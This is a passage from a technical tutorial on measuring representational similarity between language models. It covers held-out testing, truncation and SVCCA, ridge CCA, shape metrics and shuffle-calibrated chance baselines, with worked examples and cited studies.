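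This leave-one-out test has a small leak because the researchers compute each emotion's direction by subtracting the mean of all six, which lets the held-out emotion influence the five training directions. Their control largely corrects for this. They shuffle one model's emotion labels 500 times and rerun the whole procedure on directions prepared in the same way, so the shuffled scores benefit from the same leak. The real scores are 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

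Some of the paper's cosines are not held-out scores. The researchers also align all three models jointly with generalized Procrustes, which rotates each model toward a shared average, and build a shared subspace from the averaged emotion directions. The mean cosines they report, 0.57 to 0.64, compare each direction with its projection onto a subspace that the same directions helped to build. With 21 sets of directions in the average, even unrelated directions would have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{21}\approx0.22$. For a held-out test, the researchers left Gemma-3 out of the average and mapped the averaged directions into it using only paired images. The cosine with the model's own directions was 0.63 with neutral faces and 0.42 with ImageNet for the 12-billion-parameter version, and 0.59 and 0.39 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

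A higher cosine did not mean stronger steering. In the smaller Gemma-3, directions mapped from a single model using neutral faces had cosines of 0.70 to 0.75 and raised the matching log-probability by 2.66 to 2.90. The averaged directions had a lower cosine, 0.63, but raised it by 3.59. Researchers who want to transfer concept directions therefore need to test steering directly on held-out inputs.

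### When a held-out score is still too high

Near-duplicate stimuli on both sides of the split push the held-out score up toward the in-sample score. Suppose two unrelated models have equal variance in all 4,096 directions, and half of the test stimuli are exact copies of training stimuli. With 500 training stimuli, the copies score 0.97 and the others 0, so the held-out score is about 0.49. Prompts generated from a template or by a language model often differ in only a word or two, and they have nearly the same effect as exact copies. To detect near-duplicates, researchers can find the training stimulus most similar to each test stimulus, both by wording and by activations, and check whether the held-out score falls when they drop the closest matches.

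A fitted map can score well on held-out stimuli just by matching the models' mean activations. If 80% of the squared length of every activation vector comes from a constant vector in each model, a rotation that maps one constant to the other gives a cosine of about 0.8 on any new stimulus, even if the models are otherwise unrelated. Subtracting the training means removes this effect, but it doesn't remove differences in mean between subsets of the stimuli, such as questions and statements. If both subsets appear in training and test, a map that matches only the difference between questions and statements will still get a positive score.

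Prompt length, a continuous variable, causes the same problem. If 30% of each model's variance follows prompt length and the models share nothing else, the held-out Procrustes score is 0.30 and the top CCA correlation is close to 1, no matter how carefully the researcher splits the stimuli. Overfitting doesn't inflate this score, because the models do share this structure, but the score isn't evidence that they represent concepts similarly. Researchers can fix this by matching stimuli for length, or by fitting each model's dependence on length on the training stimuli and subtracting it from the activations for all stimuli before fitting the map.

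Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, use a frozen map to test what a match depends on. They fit Procrustes and linear maps between two models' activations on ordinary sentences. They then alter the second model's test sentences, for example by changing who does what to whom while keeping most of the words, and apply the map without refitting. The first model still receives the original sentences. If the score barely falls, the map relies on something the change left intact, such as the topic or the vocabulary.

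A stricter control removes all content from one side of the comparison. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trains language models to match brain recordings and measures the match with centered kernel alignment, the inner-product score described earlier. A model trained on a target with its content removed still scored 0.31 against the true recordings, although the target itself scored only 0.20.

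A map can pass a careful test in one domain and fail in another. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between embedding models and passed the mapped vectors to a classifier trained on the target model. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, three pairs of models reached 94% to 97% accuracy with maps fitted on TREC's own training questions. With maps fitted on Wikipedia text and film reviews, the same pairs reached 58% to 66%, where chance is 17%. On news articles, accuracy fell less, from about 92% to between 71% and 86%. The loss of 30 points or more on TREC suggests that the fitted map depends considerably on the text, although Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task.

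Xing and colleagues found a similar dependence on the stimuli used for fitting and testing. The rotation fitted on neutral faces gave a cosine of 0.70 for emotion directions computed from faces, but only 0.21 for directions computed from written stories. The rotation fitted on ImageNet gave 0.47 for the face directions and 0.29 for the story directions.

The choice of stimuli affects how well two models agree, even when no map is fitted. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. The mean correlation was 0.48 for a varied set of sentences and 0.33 for sentences that shared a syntactic form but differed in meaning. Procrustes and linear maps also gave their lowest scores on the sentences with a shared syntactic form. A held-out score estimates performance on new stimuli from the same distribution as the test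 set. A general claim about two models therefore needs at least one test set from a domain absent from the training set.

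## Limiting the fit by truncation or a ridge penalty

Held-out testing measures overfitting but doesn't reduce it. Researchers can reduce it by restricting the fit. They can truncate the activations, fitting only on the leading $k$ principal components of each model, or add a ridge penalty, which makes the fit rely less on low-variance directions. Either restriction has to be tight enough for the number of stimuli. With 500 stimuli, CCA on 50 components still gives a top correlation of 0.6 for unrelated models, and the common rule of keeping 99% of the variance can leave the fit nearly saturated.

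### SVCCA and the 99% rule

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the best-known form of truncation for comparing neural networks. The method has four steps:

1. Center each model's activations and compute their principal components.
2. Keep the leading components until together they account for 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the two sets of components.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

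CCA alone doesn't show which directions matter to a layer, and Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions were mostly noise. In one test, they restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to the first 25 directions they found with SVCCA, and the classifier's accuracy stayed almost the same.

The average in step 4 should be taken over the components kept. Raghu and colleagues describe the divisor as the size of the smaller layer, which a reader could take to mean its original width. If 50 of 4,096 components are kept and all 50 correlations are 1, dividing their sum by 50 gives 1, while dividing it by 4,096 gives about 0.01.

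The 99% rule limits overfitting only if few components are needed to reach 99%. Suppose two unrelated models each have 4,096 dimensions, with 90% of the variance spread equally over 50 directions and the remaining 10% over the other 4,046. With 500 stimuli, the first 50 sample components account for about 91% of the variance and the other 449 for about 0.02% each, so the rule keeps roughly 410 components. Two 410-dimensional subspaces of a 499-dimensional space must share at least 321 dimensions, so at least 321 of the 410 canonical correlations equal 1. SVCCA therefore gives a mean correlation of about 0.86 for these unrelated models. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, the rule would keep about 488 components and the mean would be 0.98.

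Collecting more stimuli helps less than one might expect, because the rule then keeps more components. In the first example, it keeps about 2,900 components with 10,000 stimuli, and the top chance correlation is still about 0.9.

The rule did less harm in some of the original experiments. When Raghu and colleagues compared two versions of the same convolutional layer, they treated every pixel position of every image as a separate data point. This gave them far more rows than channels, although neighboring pixels are not independent. A language-model study with a few hundred prompts does not have this surplus of rows.

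### Choosing k from the number of stimuli

A fixed $k$ avoids this problem because it does not grow with $n$. The chance formulas for CCA then apply with $k$ in place of $d$. In the example above, keeping 50 components lowers the mean chance correlation from 0.86 to 0.27. The top chance correlation is 0.6, compared with the 0.16 calculated earlier for Gorbett and Jana, who used 64 components and a much larger training set.

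The substitution is valid because PCA is run on each model separately. It does not use the pairing between the models, so it cannot create a correlation between unrelated ones. The substitution is no longer valid if the researcher tries several values of $k$ and reports the one with the highest in-sample score. The formulas also assume that the stimuli are independent and that no component consists mainly of a few extreme stimuli.

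To choose $k$, first decide how high a top correlation $t$ would be acceptable from chance alone. Solving $4c(1-c)=t^2$ for $c=k/(n-1)$ gives

$$k\le\frac{n-1}{2}\Big(1-\sqrt{1-t^2}\Big)\approx\frac{n\,t^2}{4}.$$

| Independent stimuli $n$ | Largest $k$ for $t=0.2$ | Largest $k$ for $t=0.3$ | Largest $k$ for $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 11 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 46 | 133 |
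| 5,000 | 50 | 115 | 334 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 230 | 669 |

A simple rule is to keep at most one component per 100 independent stimuli, which limits the largest correlation expected by chance to about 0.2. For token-level data, $n$ is the effective number of independent stimuli, so 10,000 tokens equivalent to 1,500 independent stimuli allow 15 components. When $k$ is below about ten, the formula is only approximate, and shuffling the pairs gives a more accurate chance level.

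The rule sets an upper limit on $k$, and a smaller value may generalize better. The nested selection described in the previous section is one way to choose among the values below the limit. It is best to avoid a cutoff between components with nearly equal variance, because such components mix freely from sample to sample and the subspace kept would depend heavily on which stimuli the study used.

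### Two truncation settings on the same data

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) compares language models with image models on captioned images, using a fixed number of components for each method. For CCA, it reduces each model's activations to 50 components and reports the largest correlation. For SVCCA, it keeps ten components and reports the mean correlation. As a control, it pairs the captions with white-noise images, or the real images with text from *The Great Gatsby*.

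| Pairing | Top of 50 correlations | Mean of 10 correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching captions | 0.89–0.95 | 0.42–0.51 |
| Unrelated images or text | 0.47–0.51 | 0.10–0.13 |

The two columns describe the same models, so most of the difference between 0.95 and 0.5 comes from the choice of summary. The scores for unrelated pairs are close to what chance predicts. In the tests that replaced a word or phrase in the caption, both control scores are about what the formulas give for 700 to 850 independent stimuli. Yoon and colleagues report training sets of 200 to 1,000 image–text pairs, which is the same order of magnitude.

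If $c$ is about 0.06, as those control scores suggest, the inversion formula for CCA lowers a top correlation of 0.94 only to 0.93. The similarity is therefore real, but one shared direction is enough to produce a high top correlation. Truncation has removed most of the inflation here, but captions that got one detail of the image wrong still scored almost the same as correct ones.

### What truncation discards

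PCA ranks directions by variance, which may have little to do with their relevance to the concept under study. Suppose half of the prompts involve deception, and this shifts both models' activations along a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. In the earlier example, each of the 50 leading components accounts for about 1.8%. Truncating to 50 components would discard the deception direction from both models, so the score would not depend on how similarly the two models represent deception.

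The image-classifier result of Raghu and colleagues gives only limited reassurance on this point, because their classifier separated ten classes, while a language model must choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. They also projected onto directions chosen by SVCCA, which need not be the directions with the most variance.

Researchers interested in a concept direction $v$ can check what share of it survives truncation by computing $\|V_k^\top v\|^2/\|v\|^2$, where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ components kept. They can also train a classifier for the concept on the truncated activations and compare its held-out accuracy with that of a classifier trained on all the coordinates. If accuracy drops substantially for either language model, the truncated comparison does not test that concept.

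Choosing the subspace with concept labels instead of PCA can preserve the concept, but the labels have to come from stimuli that the comparison does not use. With 500 stimuli and 4,096 coordinates, for any set of labels, each model has a direction that reproduces them exactly. If a researcher finds that direction in both models and then runs CCA on the same stimuli, the top correlation is 1 by construction.

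### Outlier coordinates

Language models commonly have a few coordinates whose activations are hundreds of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token of the input. Centering the activations removes an outlier that has the same value for every stimulus, but one that varies across stimuli can dominate the leading components.

Suppose the stimuli are all the tokens of many 25-token sentences. One outlier coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of each sentence and near 0 at all other tokens. The other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The outlier's variance is $0.04\cdot0.96\cdot1000^2=38{,}400$, or about 90% of the total, so it becomes the first principal component.

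If a second model has an outlier of the same kind, the top canonical correlation is close to 1. This correlation is real and will persist in any held-out test, but it shows only that both models treat the first token differently from the others. Procrustes scores would also be high, because the outlier accounts for 90% of the variance in each model.

Outliers can also make the 99% rule keep too few components. If one coordinate has a million times the variance of each of the other 4,095, it accounts for 99.6% of the total, and the rule keeps a single component. So the same threshold can keep nearly $n$ components in one layer and only one in the next. With a fixed $k$, outliers take up only a few of the components.

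The simplest remedy is to leave first tokens out of the comparison, or to use the same token position for every stimulus. Another is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training stimuli before running PCA. This gives every coordinate equal variance, including those that contain mostly noise, and it makes the result depend on the model's coordinate system. Researchers can run the comparison with and without the few largest coordinates to see whether outliers affect the score. If the score changes substantially, the report should include both values.

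### Projection-weighted CCA

Weighting the canonical correlations unequally is less drastic than discarding components. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that a plain average gives too much weight to directions that hardly matter. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had leveled off, so they interpreted those directions as noise.

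Their projection-weighted score gives more weight to canonical variables that account for more of the original activations. Let $h_i=Xw_i$ be the $i$-th canonical variable, scaled to unit length, and let $x_j$ be the $j$-th column of $X$. Then

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle| .$$

Morcos and colleagues tested the projection-weighted CCA score on synthetic data in which two networks shared some dimensions and had unrelated noise in the rest. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average of the canonical correlations fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and the projection-weighted score stayed roughly constant.

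This weighting corrects an average that is too low because of irrelevant dimensions, whereas overfitting makes the average too high. The weights cannot correct for overfitting because the correlations they multiply are already inflated. Even with more stimuli than coordinates, weighting does not lower the chance level. If the second model's activations are unrelated Gaussian noise, the orientation of the canonical variables in the first model's space does not depend on the size of their correlations. High correlations are then no more likely than low ones to get large weights, so the expected weighted score equals the expected plain average. For 4,096 coordinates and 41,000 stimuli, both are 0.27.

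The absolute values in $\alpha_i$ also weaken the weighting. Suppose that, with unlimited stimuli, two models share one direction that holds 90% of the variance and are unrelated in the other 4,095. The unweighted average correlation is 0.0002. If every direction is spread over many coordinates, the projection-weighted score is still only about 0.045, because thousands of small weights add up. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the share of the first model's variance that a linear regression on the second explains, which is 0.90 in this example. Unlike the original score, the squared version doesn't change when the activations are rotated.

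Both versions take their weights from one model, so swapping the models changes the score. A report needs to state which model supplied the weights, or give the average of the scores from both directions. Morcos and colleagues combined the weighting with a variance threshold in some experiments. When they compared networks of different widths, they used a random subset of 128 filters from each to keep the number of dimensions the same.

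### Kornblith's layer-matching test

The best-known comparison of these scores is the test from vision research, described earlier, in which Kornblith and colleagues matched layers across copies of a network. The table gives the percentage of correct matches and adds the results for SVCCA, projection weighting and linear regression. For the Transformers, the researchers took activations from four positions within each sublayer.

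| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, range over four positions |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Centered kernel alignment, linear | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

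On the convolutional networks, neither SVCCA nor projection weighting did much better than the 11% expected from guessing. SVCCA used the 99% variance threshold, and Kornblith and colleagues found no other threshold that recovered the layer structure. One likely reason is that a variance threshold keeps different numbers of components in different layers, so the chance level varies between pairs of layers, as it does for plain CCA when layer widths differ. A fixed $k$ would have given every pair the same chance level, but all the SVCCA variants in the paper used variance thresholds.

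The ranking was different for the Transformers. SVCCA did worse than plain CCA at every position, for both the mean and the mean squared correlation. Overfitting was a smaller problem there, as explained earlier, so truncation discarded information with little benefit. Linear centered kernel alignment, which was nearly perfect on the convolutional networks, did worse than plain CCA at three of the four positions.

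The test evaluates rankings, so a score can pass it and still be far too high. If the scores for all pairs of layers were inflated equally, the same layer would still rank as most similar. Passing the test is therefore a reason to trust comparisons between layers, but not a reason to trust a statement such as "the alignment is 0.8".

### Ridge CCA

Truncation either keeps a component or drops it, while a ridge penalty reduces each component's influence gradually. Ridge CCA, which Kornblith and colleagues trace to Vinod's work from 1976, adds a penalty on the length of the weight vectors to the denominator of the correlation:

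$$\sigma_1=\max_{w,v}\ \frac{(Xw)^\top(Yv)}{\sqrt{\|Xw\|^2+\kappa_X\|w\|^2}\;\sqrt{\|Yv\|^2+\kappa_Y\|v\|^2}} .$$

A direction with little variance needs a long weight vector to produce a large projection. The ridge penalty increases with the length of the vector, which reduces the fit's use of such directions. Later pairs of weight vectors must satisfy orthogonality constraints that also include the penalty.

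The formula amounts to incomplete whitening. Let $\lambda_i$ be the sum of squares of $X$ along its $i$-th principal component. Ordinary CCA rescales every component to length 1. Ridge CCA rescales it to squared length

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_X},$$

which is close to 1 for components with $\lambda_i$ far above the penalty and close to 0 for those far below. Truncation corresponds to setting this factor to 1 for the first $k$ components and to 0 for the others. The sum of the factors serves as an effective number of components.

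As the penalties grow, all the factors become proportional to $\lambda_i$, and the incompletely whitened activations become a scaled-down copy of the original ones. The fit then looks for directions with high *covariance* instead of high correlation. The maximum $\sigma_1$ itself shrinks toward zero, so it is not a similarity score. For two identical models and a component with $\lambda=\kappa$, it is only 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues therefore consider normalized versions. If $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the incompletely whitened activations, one of them is

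$$\frac{\|\tilde X^\top\tilde Y\|_F^2}{\|\tilde X^\top\tilde X\|_F\,\|\tilde Y^\top\tilde Y\|_F} .$$

For models with the same number of dimensions and full-rank activations, this equals the mean squared canonical correlation with no penalty and linear centered kernel alignment with a very large one. If we use the nuclear norm instead and normalize as in the Procrustes score, the measure moves from the mean canonical correlation to ordinary Procrustes as the penalty grows. Kornblith and colleagues also show that the measure approaches linear regression, under a slightly different normalization, when one model is left unpenalized and the penalty on the other is raised.

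The next table shows how the penalty changes the chance level in the earlier example of two unrelated models with 500 stimuli, where 50 strong directions account for 90% of the variance. The table gives the penalty as a multiple of the sum of squares of one weak component. The score is the normalized one above, averaged over random pairings of the stimuli.

| Penalty | Factor for strong components | Factor for weak components | Chance score |
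|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | 0.12 |

Truncating to the 50 strong components gives a chance score of 0.10, so a strong penalty does almost as well without a cutoff. But a penalty helps much only if the directions differ in variance. If all 4,096 had equal variance, even an unlimited penalty would lower the chance score only from 1 to about 0.89.

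### Choosing the penalty

The held-out score is the natural criterion for choosing $\kappa$. The researcher tries penalties spaced by factors of ten and compares the ordinary correlations of the projections on the inner validation part. These correlations must not include the penalty, because small penalties would then look better just for shrinking $\sigma$ less.

The penalty needs to be relative to the scale of the activations. $\lambda_i$ is a sum over stimuli, so doubling $n$ roughly doubles it and makes a fixed $\kappa$ about half as strong. Multiplying all activations by ten makes the same $\kappa$ a hundred times weaker. Setting $\kappa_X$ to a fixed multiple of the average $\lambda_i$, and $\kappa_Y$ likewise for the second model, avoids both problems.

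Kornblith and colleagues recommend against ridge CCA for exploratory comparison, even with cross-validation. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and that sample size biases the resulting estimate. They also point out that regularization improves a map's performance on new data but makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. These objections matter most when the aim is to rank many pairs of models or layers. Validation would choose a different penalty for each pair, so one pair might get a score close to CCA and another a score close to centered kernel alignment. Using one relative penalty for all pairs, chosen in advance, keeps the scores comparable. The objections matter less when building a map between two particular models, because the aim is then to perform well on new stimuli.

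### Partial whitening in the shape-metric family

The family of measures between CCA and Procrustes mentioned at the start comes from *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. It also whitens incompletely, but with a different formula. For centered activations, it replaces $X$ with

$$X\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

does the same for $Y$, and then finds the best rotation. With $\alpha=0$ this is CCA, and with $\alpha=1$ it is Procrustes. The arccosine of the resulting score is a proper distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for clustering many models.

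This family has the same endpoints as ridge CCA, but between those endpoints the two families treat low-variance directions very differently. One example has three components with lengths (square roots of $\lambda_i$) of 10, 1 and 0.01.

| Method | Length 10 becomes | Length 1 becomes | Length 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge CCA, $\kappa=1$ | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.010 |
| Shape metric, $\alpha=0.5$ | 5.5 | 1 | 0.505 |
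| Procrustes | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The ridge penalty leaves the smallest component negligible, but the shape metric expands it to half the length of the middle one, because it gives every component a length of at least $1-\alpha$. Language-model activations have thousands of such small components, so an intermediate $\alpha$ can retain much of CCA's overfitting. A ridge penalty or a fixed $k$ is better for reducing overfitting. The shape-metric family suits studies that have many stimuli and need a distance between models. Its results depend on the scale of the activations, so both models' activations should have the same total variance before whitening.

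### Comparing classes of maps on held-out stimuli

Researchers can also fit several maps, each less restricted than the last, and measure how much each improves held-out prediction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, do this within single models. They give a model the same stimuli under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and fit a map from the activations under one prompt to those under the other.

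The study compares five classes of map. The simplest adds a constant vector. The second also allows a rotation and one overall scale factor, as in Procrustes, and the third scales each axis separately after the rotation. The fourth is an affine map, with any matrix and a constant shift, fitted with a ridge penalty of 1. The fifth is a neural network with one hidden layer. The study covers three language models and three vision-language models, with 1,000 to 1,920 stimuli per dataset and five-fold cross-validation.

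On held-out stimuli, the constant shift explained the largest part of the change between prompts. The affine map added the next most, followed by the rotation. Separate axis scaling and the neural network added little. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also inserted the mapped activations into the model and let it continue. In one example, the model had been asked whether there were people in a photograph, and the map was meant to make it answer how many. The affine map led to the answer "10", as did activations from the "how many" prompt. The shift and both kinds of rotation led to "two".

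Held-out scores do not automatically increase with extra parameters, so the comparison supports the conclusion that simple maps account for much of what a prompt changes. The contrast between the rotation and the affine map is less secure because each training fold had at most 1,536 stimuli, too few to span Llama-3-8B's 4,096 coordinates. As shown earlier, a rotation maps directions outside the span of the training stimuli arbitrarily. The affine map's ridge penalty makes it send those directions to nearly zero, which adds less error.

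To estimate the size of this advantage in an extreme case, suppose the true map is an unknown random rotation and all 4,096 directions have equal variance. With 1,536 training stimuli, the fitted rotation would explain 37% of the change on new stimuli, by the paper's measure. An affine map with a small penalty would explain another 31%, even though the true map is a pure rotation. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the effect in the study was probably much smaller. The rotation also improved on the constant shift on average, which would be unlikely if most of the variance lay outside the span. Still, some of the affine map's advantage may come from its penalty rather than its ability to mix coordinates.

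Activations in language models tend to grow with depth, so the fixed penalty of 1 constrains the fit more in early layers than in late ones. This could explain part of the affine map's growing contribution in deeper layers.

The small gain from the neural network is also weak evidence against nonlinear structure. The network has 512 hidden units, so its outputs lie in at most 512 dimensions apart from a constant shift, while the affine map can use up to 1,535. The network cannot reproduce every affine map the study fitted, even though the paper presents the five classes as nested. Cheng and Kriegeskorte do say that the network's contribution is only a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could explain.

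Truncating both models' activations to the same $k$ components before fitting, with $k$ well below the number of training stimuli, can avoid these problems. The training data then fully determine the rotation, and every class of map uses the same directions. Choosing each class's penalty on the validation set makes comparisons among the flexible maps fair.

### Which restriction suits which question

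| Question | Suitable restriction | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models share their main directions of variation? | CCA on a fixed $k$, at most about one component per 100 independent stimuli | $k$, the variance kept in each model, and held-out correlations |
| Do the models place the stimuli at similar distances from one another? | Procrustes, with truncation if weak directions raise the chance level | The chance level and the share of variance in the leading components |
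| How well can one model's activations predict the other's? | Linear regression with a ridge penalty chosen on validation stimuli | Held-out explained variance and the penalty relative to the activations' scale |
| Does a particular concept direction carry over? | A map fitted on unrelated stimuli, with $k$ large enough to retain the direction | The share of the direction that survives truncation in each model |
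| Which layers correspond? | The same $k$, or the same relative penalty, for every pair of layers | The ranking, with the chance level for each pair |
| Is the relation a rotation or a more general linear map? | Both maps on the same $k$ components, with $k$ well below the number of training stimuli | The held-out score of each map and how its penalty was chosen |

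## Comparing the score with shuffled pairs

Truncation and ridge penalties lower the score that unrelated models get by chance, but not to zero. To measure the remaining chance score, researchers can shuffle the order of the prompts in one model's activations and compute the score again. Shuffling pairs each prompt's activations in one model with those of a random prompt in the other, so any remaining similarity arises by chance.

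The earlier formulas give the chance level only under assumptions such as independent stimuli or equal variance in all directions. Shuffling doesn't need an assumption about variance, because it leaves each model's activations unchanged and alters only which rows go together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact result for linear centered kernel alignment that shows how much the variances matter. Averaged over all shuffles, the score is

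$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the two models' effective dimensionalities, as defined in the section on Procrustes. With 500 stimuli and 4,096 coordinates, this average is about 0.89 if every direction has equal variance and about 0.002 if one direction carries 90% of it. The Procrustes chance level for the same two cases is 0.97 and 0.14, and it has no comparable exact formula.

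### The procedure

Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to compute a p-value and a rescaled score:

1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ on the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activations and rerun the whole analysis. Do this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives, usually 0.05.
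4. Compute the p-value and the rescaled score:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1},\qquad s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, $\tau$ is the 191st smallest of 201 scores. These include the real score because, if the models are unrelated, the real pairing is another random pairing. Its score is then equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, so it exceeds $\tau$ at most 5% of the time.

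Every choice that depends on the pairing has to be repeated for each shuffle. If a researcher picks the truncation rank or ridge penalty that gives the best score on the real pairs, they have to pick it again for each set of shuffled pairs, using the same rule. Otherwise the selection raises only the real score, and the baseline is too low.

Each shuffle in a Procrustes or CCA analysis requires a new singular value decomposition, which is slow at full width. When there are fewer stimuli than coordinates, a researcher can first express each model's centered activations in an orthonormal basis for their span. With 500 stimuli, each shuffle then requires decomposing a 499 by 499 matrix instead of a 4,096 by 4,096 one, which gives the same scores with roughly 550 times less computation.

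### An example with invented scores

The table applies the procedure to three Procrustes comparisons, each with 200 shuffles. All the scores and counts are invented.

| Comparison | Real score | Critical value $\tau$ | Shuffled scores at or above the real one | $p$ | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.46 | 14 | 0.07 | 0 |

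For A, the rescaled score is $(0.62-0.46)/(1-0.46)\approx0.30$. B's raw score is higher than A's, but its rescaled score is lower because its activations produce more similarity by chance. A and B have the same p-value because both are at $1/201$, the smallest value that 200 shuffles can give.

The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for every version of the Procrustes score that increases with $s$, but the rescaled score depends on the version. Gröger and colleagues use one minus the ratio of the Procrustes distance to the norm of one model's activations. If both models' activations have the same norm, A's rescaled score with this version is $1-\sqrt{0.38/0.54}\approx0.16$ instead of 0.30.

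A rescaled score can be too low or too high to serve as an estimate of the population score. In the earlier example with 41,000 stimuli, the population score is 0.5, the in-sample score is 0.54 and the chance level is 0.27. Rescaling gives about 0.37, which is too low. In the example of two models that share only one dominant direction, the population score is 0.90, but 500 stimuli give an in-sample score of 0.997 and a rescaled score of about 0.996. Shuffling disrupts the match in the shared direction as well as in the others, so comparison with the baseline can't show that the rest of the match is due to chance. Repeating the test without the leading component makes this visible, because real and shuffled pairs then both score about 0.97.

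### Tests on synthetic data and pretrained models

Gröger and colleagues first tested the procedure on unrelated synthetic activations with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They drew the values from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions and used 200 shuffles. Most raw scores rose with the number of dimensions per sample, while the rescaled scores stayed at zero. The false-positive rate was at most 5% in every configuration. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

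They then applied it to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. They compared 12 language models with 17 image models on 1,024 images and their captions, giving 204 pairs with 0.19 to 8 dimensions per sample. For each pair they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, then correlated these scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' capability.

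| Score | Model pairs | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear centered kernel alignment | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Nearest-neighbor overlap is the average share of a stimulus's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Its chance level is $10/(n-1)$ regardless of the models' width, so calibration hardly changes its trend.

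The Procrustes result comes from a subset with four image models because running the shuffles for all 17 required too much computation. The subset has 48 pairs but only 12 language models, and with 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.39 would not be distinguishable from zero. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which stimuli are neighbors, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

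### Searching over layers

Taking the best layer pair inflates the score, as shown in the section on held-out testing, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that if every layer pair has the same average chance score, the expected inflation is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of layer pairs. Going from 2 to 128 layers per model raises this limit by a factor of about 2.6.

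Their remedy is to calibrate the highest score across all layer pairs by comparing it with the highest scores from shuffled data. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering to all layers of one model, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and records the highest. Using one reordering for all layers preserves the real similarity between layers within each model.

Testing each layer pair separately and then picking the best inflates the result. With 1,024 independent layer pairs from unrelated models, about 51 would pass a 5% test by chance. Gröger and colleagues found this inflation in simulations with 2 to 128 layers, and removed it by comparing the highest score across all layer pairs with the highest score from each shuffle.

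Calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs can hide a real relation if the chance level differs between them. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.55 with a chance level of 0.20, and another scores 0.53 with a chance level of 0.52. The real maximum is 0.55 and the shuffled maximum is about 0.52, so the rescaled score is only 0.06. Calibrated on its own, the first pair would score 0.44.

Shi and colleagues show that this problem affects the evidence on convergence. They compared image models with four families of language models and used rank correlations to measure how strongly linear centered kernel alignment increased with language-model size.

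| Language models | Size trend, raw maximum | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The layer pair with the highest chance level determined the critical value, and this level rose with model size. In Pythia the raw score rose faster, so the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the score at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their evidence is limited because it includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and because a different normalization of the activations reversed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer.

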